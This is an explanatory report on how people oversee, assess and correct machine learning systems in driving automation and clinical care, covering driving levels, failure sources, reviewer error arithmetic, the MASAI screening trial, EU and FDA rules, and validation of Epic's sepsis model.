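# Human oversight and correction of safety-critical machine learning systems in driving and medicine

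## How machine learning is used, and goes wrong, in cars and clinics

Machine learning makes software from examples. An engineer collects inputs together with the right answers, and an algorithm works out a calculation that reproduces those answers, whereas in ordinary programming the engineer writes the rules. Carmakers and robotaxi companies use such software to steer and brake; hospitals use it to read scans, warn staff that a patient is getting worse and draft reports. Both uses are safety-critical, meaning that a failure can injure or kill someone. Both also involve some form of human oversight, in which people monitor the system, judge its outputs and can change or stop what it does.

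### Neural networks, weights and data

Nearly all these systems contain a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic. A camera image enters it as a grid of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own set of numbers, called weights, then adds up the products and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. The next layer does the same with those totals, and so on through dozens of layers. The last layer produces a few numbers that engineers read as scores, say 0.93 for "pedestrian" and 0.04 for "cyclist". The weights, also called parameters, hold what the network has learned, so two networks with the same layout but different weights can do different jobs, such as finding pedestrians and finding tumours.

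*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describes how a vision system is trained. An algorithm compares the network's answers with the labels in the training data, combines the errors into a single number called the loss, and adjusts the network's millions or billions of weights to reduce it. The loss seldom reaches zero, and even a network with zero loss on its training data may fail on the next image. Statistical theory provides limits on the error, but under assumptions that real use violates. Engineers therefore hold back some labelled examples as test data and score the trained network on them. The score is a reasonable forecast of performance only if the cases the system meets in use resemble the test cases, and many of the problems in driving and medicine arise when they do not.

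Neural networks have cut the error rate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, from 26 percent to under 3 percent, according to the National Academies. An error rate of 5 percent counts as excellent on ImageNet, while standards for critical software envisage less than one failure per billion hours of operation. The comparison is rough, because errors per photograph and failures per hour are different units, and a car captures many images of the same pedestrian within a second. But a network that misses someone in one image is likely to miss the same person in the next, so the extra images help less than one might hope.

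Nobody can read a network's rules from its weights the way a reviewer reads a program's rules from its code. Ordinary software may contain a line that makes the car brake when an obstacle is closer than the stopping distance, and a reviewer can find, check and correct that line. Whatever makes a network respond to pedestrians is spread over a great many weights that also affect other responses. The National Academies committee writes that researchers can tell that a network extracts useful features from images but have difficulty determining how it defines them, so they cannot look inside for gaps in what it has learned. The boundaries between a network's categories may also be in unexpected places. In one widely reproduced example, a network classifies a picture of a school bus as an ostrich after a change too slight for the eye to notice. Interpretability methods try to show what in the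 input or inside the model produced an output.

### Driving levels

SAE International, an engineers' association, sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0, the person does all the driving. At Level 1, the car helps with steering or speed, but not both at once. A Level 5 car would drive itself everywhere and in all conditions, but nobody sells one. The products that raise questions of oversight are at Levels 2, 3 and 4, which differ mainly in the job left to the person.

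At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road, ready to take over. The best-known example is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which changes lanes and makes turns on its own. The driver remains responsible at all times, as TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* notes. Tesla added "Supervised" to the name after California regulators accused it of misleading customers, according to Osmonbekov's *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (2026). The European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026) reports that Tesla now calls the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe and that EU member states may vote on its approval on 15 December 2026.

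A Level 3 car does all the driving in certain conditions, so the driver can stop watching the road but must take over when the car signals. In December 2025, China's industry ministry approved one such car, the Level 3 version of BAIC's Arcfox AlphaS. A pilot fleet has run since January on designated routes, including an airport expressway in Beijing, and had covered more than 150,000 km by 16 October, according to People's Daily Online's *Chinese smart cars accelerate from test track to commercial competition* (2026). That is roughly what ten private motorists drive in a year. By contrast, 70.5 percent of new passenger cars in China came with Level 2 functions by July.

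Carmakers have pulled back from Level 3 automation in Europe. From March 2024 BMW charged 6,000 euros for a Level 3 system that let drivers attend to other things at up to 60 km/h on motorways with physically separated carriageways. Heise's *Autonomous Driving* reported that BMW left the option out of the 2026 version of its 7 Series, citing limited benefit and weak demand, after Mercedes had already pulled back from its own system. BMW is still developing the technology, according to *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026). A forecast quoted by the National Academies in 2025, that up to a tenth of new cars sold by 2030 would have Level 3, now looks optimistic.

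A Level 4 car needs nothing from the people inside it while it stays within its operating conditions, which may be particular streets, hours or weather. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, now carries the public in 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). In *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) calculated from the state regulator's data that Waymo completed about 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week. Staff elsewhere can send a Level 4 car information or advice, which is called remote assistance.

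Engineers use the term automated driving system (ADS) only for Levels 3 and above, where hardware and software together perform the whole driving task. *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a report from the International Transport Forum (ITF), an intergovernmental body, uses this definition, which excludes Tesla's supervised product. The report divides the driving software's work into locating the car, interpreting the scene, planning a path, controlling the vehicle and dealing with its users, and an unsafe manoeuvre can begin in any of these tasks.

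### Clinical systems

Medicine has no scale that is as widely used, although researchers have proposed one for surgical robots that mirrors the driving levels. The more common clinical systems differ in what they produce and who acts on it.

Image-reading systems mark suspicious areas on a scan or photograph, estimate the probability of a disease, or move urgent cases up the radiologist's list. The radiologist still looks at the image and signs the report. Risk alarms use measurements such as pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results to keep recalculating the chance that a patient will develop a condition such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They alert a nurse or doctor when that chance passes a threshold. If the hospital lowers the threshold, fewer patients are caught late but there are more false alarms.

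Developers first train generative models to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text. Such a model can draft a note from a recorded consultation, or a report from a scan, which a clinician then corrects and signs. Errors in these drafts can be hard to spot because the text reads so well. The National Academies mention models that put non-existent information into a medical summary in confident wording.

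A few devices make decisions without a clinician. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised the first, IDx-DR (since renamed LumineticsCore), in 2018. It analyses retinal photographs of people with diabetes and determines whether they should see an eye specialist or be tested again in a year. This is about as close as medicine comes to Level 4 driving automation. No specialist reads the photograph before the patient gets the result, so safety depends heavily on using the device only with the patients and camera for which the regulator authorised it.

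### Four sources of unsafe output

A machine learning system can do harm even when every part works as designed, whereas most machines become dangerous when a part breaks. Carmakers have a separate standard, ISO 21448, for situations that a system cannot handle even though nothing in it is broken. It helps to distinguish four sources of unsafe output because they call for different repairs.

Rare cases are the most familiar source of failure. For example, a man might carry a full-length mirror across a road at dusk, so that a car's cameras pick up a moving piece of empty street unlike anything in the training data. Engineers cannot simply list what is missing, because any two camera images differ so much, pixel by pixel, that "covered by the training data" has no clear meaning. Existing models are also poor at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Examples of rare cases are scarce for testing too.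 Developers can make artificial ones, but the ITF warns that these may introduce their own biases. In 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road at night. Its software had switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, which delayed the braking, and the human supervision also failed.

A system that used to work can stop working well when conditions change. If a hospital buys a new CT scanner whose software smooths images slightly more than the old one did, a model that flagged small lung nodules last month may now miss some of them, even though nobody has changed the model. The National Academies report that models trained on particular MRI scanners lose accuracy on images from other machines. Systems for pneumonia and retinal disease have also done poorly on data from other hospitals or devices. Outside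 medicine, a racing drone that had beaten a human champion fell well behind human pilots after the organisers altered the course slightly.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no sound connection to it. Suppose a company gathers all its driving footage in one city, where buses stop only at yellow shelters. The network learns to predict a stop wherever there is a yellow shelter, so it fails to predict stops in the next city, where the shelters are grey. Testing on more footage from the first city would not have revealed the fault, because that footage contains the same coincidence. Researchers have found such shortcuts in real models.

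Wrong priorities between goals can cause harm even when the system has recognised everything correctly. Driving software has to avoid collisions, make progress and spare its passengers jolts. In a simple version it might choose the path with the lowest total cost:

cost = *a* × collision risk + *b* × discomfort + *c* × delay

If passengers complain about harsh braking and the engineers raise *b*, the car could later detect a child near the kerb, estimate the risk correctly, and still slow gently when it should brake hard. Training the system on more pictures of children would not help, because the fault lies in the numbers *a*, *b* and *c*.

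Outside observers often cannot tell which source of error caused a failure. In 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into Teslas that ran red lights with Full Self-Driving engaged. The investigation began with six reported crashes, four of which caused injuries, according to Osmonbekov. A car that runs a red light may have missed the light, matched it to the wrong lane, or detected it correctly but given more importance to something else.

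### How the road differs from the ward

Both fields face all four sources, but the people who are supposed to catch the error have very different amounts of time to do it. At 100 km/h a car covers about 28 metres a second, so a driver who needs two seconds to notice and react has gone more than 50 metres. NHTSA wants to know, among other things, whether the Tesla drivers had any warning or enough time to respond. A radiologist has minutes for a scan, and a drafted letter can usually wait a day or two. The time to respond to an alarm for a patient who is getting worse falls somewhere in between, while the time to correct a surgical robot is closer to that in a car.

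Driving errors also tend to be easier to notice. An attentive driver notices the car drifting, other road users may notice too, and the cameras record it. A clinical error can look exactly like a correct result. A scan with a missed tumour and a scan of a healthy chest are both reported as having no finding, and the patient cannot judge whether the report is right. Often only the clinician reviewing the output could notice the error.

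Some errors take longer to discover than others. A collision is obvious at once, and since 2021 NHTSA has required self-driving companies to report their crashes; by 2025 it had received more than 3,000 reports. Near misses are easier to overlook, which is one reason the ITF suggests that they too may be worth reporting. It also wants authorities to collect the distances driven, without which a crash count means little. In medicine, a biopsy may give an answer within days, but a cancer that the system missed can take a year or more to discover, and few people with a clear scan ever have a biopsy. Treatment can also hide whether an alarm was correct. If staff treat a patient after a sepsis alarm and no sepsis develops, the treatment may have worked or the alarm may have been false.

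### The cycle of oversight and correction

Keeping such a system safe is a continuing cycle, as in the example of the hospital with the new scanner. Before buying the nodule model, the hospital decides whether a radiologist will read every scan or only those the model flags. It then assesses whether the model and radiologist together are good enough for its own patients and machines. Once the model is in use, staff watch its outputs and intervene by overriding a result or switching the model off. When the system starts to miss nodules, someone has to diagnose the cause, and here they would have to consider the scanner, since the model has not changed. The repair might be to train the model on images from the new scanner, or just to change the scanner's settings. The hospital then checks that the repair works and has not produced regressions, which are cases that the system handled correctly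 before the change and now gets wrong. It releases the new version only after this check, and staff go back to watching the outputs.

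## Deciding what the human is there to do

The hospital's radiologists could read every scan or only those the nodule model flags. People would say both arrangements have a human in the loop, but only the first lets a radiologist find a nodule in a scan the model failed to flag. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), warns that many organisations install automated systems without telling staff when to step in, or even whether they may.

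### Six roles

The jobs on offer in cars and clinics fall into roughly six types, and each needs different amounts of time, information and authority.

| Role | Example | Time | Information | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant supervisor | Driver of a Level 2 car | A second or two, at any moment | The road, and some idea of what the car will do next | Brake or steer at once |
| Fallback on request | Driver of a Level 3 car | Enough to drop another activity and take in the traffic | An early warning that is hard to miss | Full control after the takeover |
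| Adviser on request | Remote assistance for a driverless car | Seconds or minutes, while the car waits safely | Live camera views and a clear question | Answer or decline; the car still does the driving |
| First or second reader | Radiologist in a screening programme | As long as an ordinary reading takes | The images, earlier scans and medical history | Recall the patient or refer the case to colleagues |
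| Approver of each output | Doctor who signs a drafted report | Enough to check the draft against its source | The scan or recording behind the draft | Edit or reject it without penalty |
| Auditor after the fact | Safety team that samples last month's cases | Days or weeks | Logs, outcomes and some cases that looked normal | Suspend the system or order a change |

A reader forms an opinion from the image, whereas an approver starts from the machine's answer. The two are easy to confuse, and a hospital can turn a reader into an approver just by showing the answer earlier. The auditor comes too late to help the patient or passenger in a particular case, but is the only one who can see how well the system works across a whole population. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that clinicians cannot judge this from alerts because they meet them one patient at a time.

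### Conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out what a person in any of these roles needs. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

- Causal power: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button does not count, and neither does an objection that nobody reads.
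- Epistemic access: the person knows enough to recognise the risk and to choose an action that would reduce it. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- Self-control: the person can decide on an action and carry it out, which someone exhausted or drunk may be unable to do.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to the interests of others.

Power, knowledge and self-control are also roughly what philosophers require before they hold someone morally responsible. An effective overseer is therefore someone we could fairly blame for a failure and who also wants to prevent it. So a company cannot pass the moral blame to an employee who could not have prevented the harm, although legal responsibility may work differently.

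The definitions do not specify how much power or knowledge is enough. Sterz and colleagues defend this vagueness by arguing that a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. Still, the vagueness makes the conditions more useful for finding a weak point than for certifying that an arrangement is safe. The conditions also affect one another. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash.

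The safety driver in the Uber crash in Tempe had the role of constant supervisor. She could brake, and she would have seen the pedestrian if she had been looking at the road, but according to the EDPS, investigators found that she was watching a television show on her phone. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar case in which monitoring a fleet of automated vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, and they count this as a loss of self-control. The Tempe driver's lapse could also be called a lack of fitting intentions, and the remedy would then be to choose or discipline drivers more carefully. Self-control seems the more useful way to think about the role, since even well-meaning people will eventually fail at a job that demands unusual vigilance. The US crash investigators also faulted Uber's system for not doing enough to ensure that the driver was watching.

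Doctors who used IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, were approvers. They could reject its recommendations, and IBM relied on them to catch errors. The EDPS reports that the system recommended unsafe or incorrect treatments in a number of cases, and that many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge it confidently. There is no reason to doubt the doctors' intentions. The missing condition was knowledge, so making recommendations easier to reject would have helped little.

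### When a reviewer adds errors

A reviewer who meets all four conditions will still make mistakes, and these matter more as the system gets better. Suppose a system errs in 1 of 100 cases, and a reviewer who checks every output catches 60 percent of the errors and wrongly overturns 2 percent of the correct outputs. Over 10,000 cases, the system makes 100 errors and the reviewer corrects 60, leaving 40. The reviewer also overturns 198 of the 9,900 correct outputs, which brings the total to 238 errors. Review has therefore raised the error rate from 1 to 2.38 per 100.

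If *e* is the system's error rate, *c* the share of errors the reviewer corrects and *f* the share of correct outputs the reviewer wrongly overturns, then:

error rate after review = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Review reduces the number of errors only if the ones it removes, *ec*, outnumber the ones it adds, (1 − *e*)*f*. The break-even false override rate is therefore:

*f* = *ec* / (1 − *e*) = (0.01 × 0.6) / 0.99 ≈ 0.006

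That is about 0.6 percent, or one wrong override in every 165 correct outputs. If a worse system erred in 10 of 100 cases, the same reviewer would cut the rate to 5.8. This reviewer reduces errors only when the system errs in more than about 3.2 percent of cases. A hospital that installs a better version of a model may therefore need to change the reviewer's job.

The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they seldom are. In the example, the reviewer introduces 3.3 errors for each one they remove. If the removed errors are missed tumours and the new ones are unnecessary follow-up scans, the review may still do more good than harm. A hospital can also lower *f* by asking a colleague to confirm each override before it takes effect.

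### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on how to divide work between people and a system comes from breast screening. European programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could select which mammograms needed two readers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading.

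*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which made up 7.2 percent of the AI group. Readers could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark suspicious areas, but readers were supposed to look at the images before turning the marks on. Sixteen radiologists took part, and they rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read.

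| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists therefore did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. The extra cancers were mainly small and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

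The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a rate up to 20 percent higher with AI support, so the new procedure passed. A press release carried by ecancer, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), announced a 12 percent reduction. The trial does not establish a reduction, because the confidence interval includes 1, which would mean no difference.

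The study also does not show how many lives the procedure saves, because the researchers did not measure deaths. They did not measure overdiagnosis either, which is the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm, but the totals are consistent with some. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the next two years. Chance may explain part of that gap, and some of the other cancers would have appeared later, but some might never have. Reassuringly, both groups had the same number of low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, the kind most associated with overdiagnosis.

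MASAI tested the allocation of readings, the scores and the marks together, so it cannot separate their effects. It took place in one country, with one make of mammography machine, one AI product and mostly experienced radiologists. At least one radiologist read every scan, so the trial did not directly test screening without human readers.

Readers in the trial did use their authority. The researchers told them to recall women in the highest 1 percent of risk scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, yet they recalled only 38.9 percent of these women. Their knowledge is the weaker point, because the researchers deliberately showed them the scores early to make them more alert to high-risk scans and less likely to recall women with low-risk ones. A cancer with a low score can therefore be missed if just one reader overlooks it, and that reader already expects to find nothing.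 The interval cancer results suggest that the benefits at least made up for this. Many Swedish regions have begun to introduce the procedure, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act does not require a person to approve each medical output. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current wording of the Act's rule on human oversight, which covers "high-risk" systems, including most medical devices that use AI. Providers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

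- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it, which experiments have found in radiologists;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system;
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

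The article requires confirmation by two people only for systems that identify individuals remotely from biometric data, such as their faces.

The list covers power and knowledge fairly well, but Sterz and colleagues note that it includes little that corresponds to their condition about intentions. It also mentions understanding the output but not the input, which is where the trouble with the hospital's new scanner began. It is also not obvious how an inspector should check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. An experiment is needed to find out whether people press a stop button in time, because a checklist can only confirm that the button exists.

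These duties do not apply yet. Sánchez reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. For AI built into regulated products, including most medical devices that use it, the amendment moved the date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. For cars, the Act leaves such requirements to the EU's vehicle-approval law.

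In the United States, a clinician's ability to check a recommendation helps determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets a 2016 law that exempts some programs. *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcription of that text by the consultancy Innolitics, lists the four conditions for exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work from medical information of the kind found in patient records or clinical guidelines. It must support a professional's decision without replacing their judgement, and it must let them independently review the basis for a recommendation so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

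To satisfy this last condition, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what data the software needs, how they developed and tested it, and what is missing or unusual in the patient's record. Software for urgent decisions fails the condition however good the explanation, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the explanation. For example, a program that estimates the risk of a future heart attack from a patient's records may be exempt from regulation as a device, but one that predicts a heart attack within 24 hours is not. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has still not defined "time-critical". Developers therefore have to guess which decisions count.

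The exemption depends on what the software allows a clinician to do, not on evidence that clinicians do it, although the FDA says some developers may need to test this with users.

### Whether every decision needs a human

One argument for putting a person in every decision is that when people review only some cases, the system itself usually selects them. It may fail to detect that a case is unfamiliar, and even if it registers high uncertainty, it may have no mechanism for handing the case to a person, as the EDPS warns. The cases that most need human judgement could therefore go unseen. A person may also know things that are not in the data, and can answer to the patient for the decision.

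However, human review takes time and, as the arithmetic shows, can make a good system worse. The requirement may also be a formality, since Sánchez observes that a clinician can satisfy a "human in the loop" rule by countersigning a recommendation without examining it. The EDPS adds that developers may skimp on testing if they expect reviewers to catch the remaining errors. The requirement would be unworkable in a driverless car, because nobody can approve steering and braking decisions that the software makes many times a second.

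Some medical systems already do well with less human involvement. In a trial with 900 people, the retinal device IDx-DR detected 87.2 percent of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of those without it. A Norwegian study of 30,724 breast examinations suggests that using AI to choose which scans radiologists read could cut their reading by about 70 percent, while missing 2.7 percent of the cancers that screening had found. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses this result, which comes from old scans, not a live programme. In double reading, two radiologists read each scan, so cutting the reading by more than half means that some women's scans would have no human reader.

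In an earlier Swedish study, scans that the AI flagged went to a consensus conference, so people still helped decide whom to recall, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* reported that AI alone performed as well as two radiologists in this study, but "alone" is misleading and makes the evidence sound stronger than it is.

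Requiring a human to approve every output is hard to defend on this evidence. It makes most sense where the system often makes mistakes, or where a person can quickly check an output against something independent, such as the original scan. Elsewhere, it may be better to save people's attention for doubtful cases. In conformal prediction, a method Sterz and colleagues describe, the system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a probability chosen in advance, such as 95 percent. If the set has one answer, the system acts on it; if it has several, a person chooses among them. For some tasks, people who choose from such a set are more accurate than people who choose freely.

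The 95 percent guarantee holds only while new cases resemble the ones engineers used to set it up, so a new scanner could invalidate it without anyone noticing. A hospital that leaves some scans unread should therefore have radiologists read a random sample of them. Otherwise the hospital may not learn of a missed cancer until the patient has symptoms.

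## Assessing a system before people rely on it

Assessment should find a system's faults before people rely on it. If a hospital finds missed cancers only when it checks a sample of unread scans, some patients have already been wrongly told they are clear. Assessment usually moves from tests that can't hurt anyone to tests that could. The assessors write down where the system will operate and what harm it might do. They test it on data from places not used in its development, look for groups and hazards it handles badly, and run it alongside current practice without acting on its output. People start to use it, under supervision, only after these tests.

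### Conditions and harms

A good safety record is evidence of safety only in the conditions where it was collected. Waymo's *Safety Impact*, the company's public crash data, compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets in cities with no appreciable snow, so it cannot be used to judge how safe the cars would be on a snowy motorway.

Clinical software has similar limits, though they are easier to overlook. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the hospital records company Epic Systems, gives every patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Epic advises hospitals to disregard the current version's scores in a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made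 up 10 to 30 percent of sepsis cases, depending on the hospital system. The published accuracy does not cover them, and a hospital needs another way to identify them.

Assessors also have to define the harm before they count it. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 hospital visits and got 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases. Crash counts also depend on the definition used. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes involving Level 4 cars and judged that in 78 percent of them a reasonable person would not have called the police. Comparing all 736 with police records of human crashes would make the automated cars look far worse than they are.

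### What the numbers on an alarm mean

Dutta and colleagues report how Epic's current model did at one possible alarm threshold, in a population where 2.9 percent of visits involved sepsis. Scaled to 10,000 visits, the results look like this:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 242 | 1,873 | 2,115 |
| No alarm | 52 | 7,833 | 7,885 |
| Total | 294 | 9,706 | 10,000 |

Four measures come from this table:

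- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition who set off the alarm: 242 / 294, or 82 percent.
- Specificity is the share of patients without it who do not: 7,833 / 9,706, or 81 percent.
- Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct: 242 / 2,115, or 11 percent.
- Negative predictive value is the share of silences that are correct: 7,833 / 7,885, or 99.3 percent.

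A model that is right about four-fifths of both the sick and the healthy is therefore wrong in eight alarms out of nine. The reason is that healthy patients outnumber septic ones by 33 to 1, so even a modest false alarm rate among them swamps the true alarms. With *p* as the share of patients who have the condition:

positive predictive value = sensitivity × *p* / [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

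If 20 percent of patients had sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would make 52 percent of alarms correct. A vendor's figure from an intensive care unit may therefore be a poor guide to performance on an ordinary ward. The negative predictive value is less impressive than it looks, since an alarm that never went off would be correct for 97.1 percent of patients.

All four measures depend on the threshold. To compare models without choosing a threshold, researchers use the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

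A model can rank patients well and still give misleading probabilities. Calibration is the match between predicted and actual risk. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 percent of the patients it gives a 10 percent risk develop the condition. Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 on Epic's scale does not mean a 60 percent risk. When they treated the scores as probabilities, the average gap between predicted and observed risk was about 5 percentage points, which is larger than the average patient's risk of 2.9 percent.

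### The Epic model in new hospitals

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before outsiders had published a thorough test. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. The model raised alarms in 18 percent of stays, yet missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67 percent. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the group it could have helped most.

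Part of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explained that Epic had relied on billing codes, which they considered imprecise. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so the model could score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspected one. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study of nine hospitals and more than 800,000 patient encounters, in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

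Version 2, which Epic released in 2022, can be retrained on each hospital's own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues followed it through 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. They set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
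| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site. But Michigan would have missed many more cases if it had used Emory's threshold of 37, so each hospital needs to set its own threshold. The estimated workload also depends on whether one counts patients or individual scores. Counting by individual scores, staff would have had to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that began within 12 hours.

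In reply to a meta-analysis of its prediction models, Epic told Vaidya, a health technology journalist, that the included studies mostly tested first-generation models and that the company already advises customers to validate locally. This reply is fair but incomplete, since more than 100 organisations were still using the original sepsis model in August 2025. A model can also perform well at a new site without retraining. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, found that a model from Duke Health kept its performance in another health system's community emergency departments.

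### Simulators and test tracks

A car company can test its driving software in a simulated version of a new city. Engineers model the streets, add traffic and pedestrians, and run the software through thousands of variations of a dangerous situation, such as a cyclist swerving around a parked van. They then repeat some of these on a closed track with a real car and dummies. If the car brakes half a second later on the track than in the simulator, the simulator is wrong about something, and engineers should trust its other results less.

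In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, through such an outside assessment. The system had 6 of the 14 driving competencies they tested for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. They also found previously unknown failures in dangerous situations. The result does not apply to commercial robotaxis, but it shows that this kind of test can identify an unsafe system before the public encounters it.

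A fixed set of scenarios loses its value once manufacturers know it, because they can tune the software to pass. The ITF recommends that authorities keep updating the scenarios and randomise them. But randomising can produce only situations that the simulator can represent. If the simulated pedestrians never turn back halfway across the road, no number of runs will show how the car responds to a pedestrian who does.

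### Looking behind the average

Epic's model had an AUC of 0.89 across all the visits that Dutta and colleagues studied, but only 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department. Two-thirds of all the patients went home from the emergency department, and almost none of them had sepsis, so much of the model's overall score came from distinguishing them from the seriously ill. The overall figure therefore overstates how well the model would perform on a ward.

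The results by race were more even, with an AUC of 0.92 for Black patients and 0.88 for white patients. Wong and colleagues likewise found no large differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those they would expect from different rates of sepsis. Even when AUCs are equal, one group may get more false alarms at the threshold the hospital uses.

For cars, safety results are broken down by type of crash. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's driverless cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often per mile than human drivers did, while other vehicles hit them from behind only 40 percent less often. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, but this was based on three crashes, and the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.38 to 3.69, so the cars could have been much safer for cyclists than human drivers or much more dangerous. Waymo's newer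 figures, to June 2026, show 9 crashes that injured cyclists, compared with the 65 predicted by its human benchmark, which largely resolves this uncertainty for the cities covered. The ITF wants regulators to examine shifts in who bears the risk, since average safety can improve while one group of road users becomes less safe.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases but nobody sees its output. Dutta and colleagues ran one at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham from March to August 2024. The model scored every adult patient, and the hospitals stored the scores without showing them to clinicians.

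Testing an alarm silently, with its output hidden from staff, matters because a live alarm can make its own predictions look correct. Under the definition of sepsis that researchers use most, a patient counts as possibly infected if staff take a culture and give antibiotics. An alarm may prompt them to do both, and its prediction then looks correct. Wong and colleagues could not avoid this problem because their hospitals depended on a sepsis alarm and could not turn it off. They switched to the new model and ran the old one in the background. They acknowledge that this may have made the new model look better than it was, though sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, which suggests that the effect was small.

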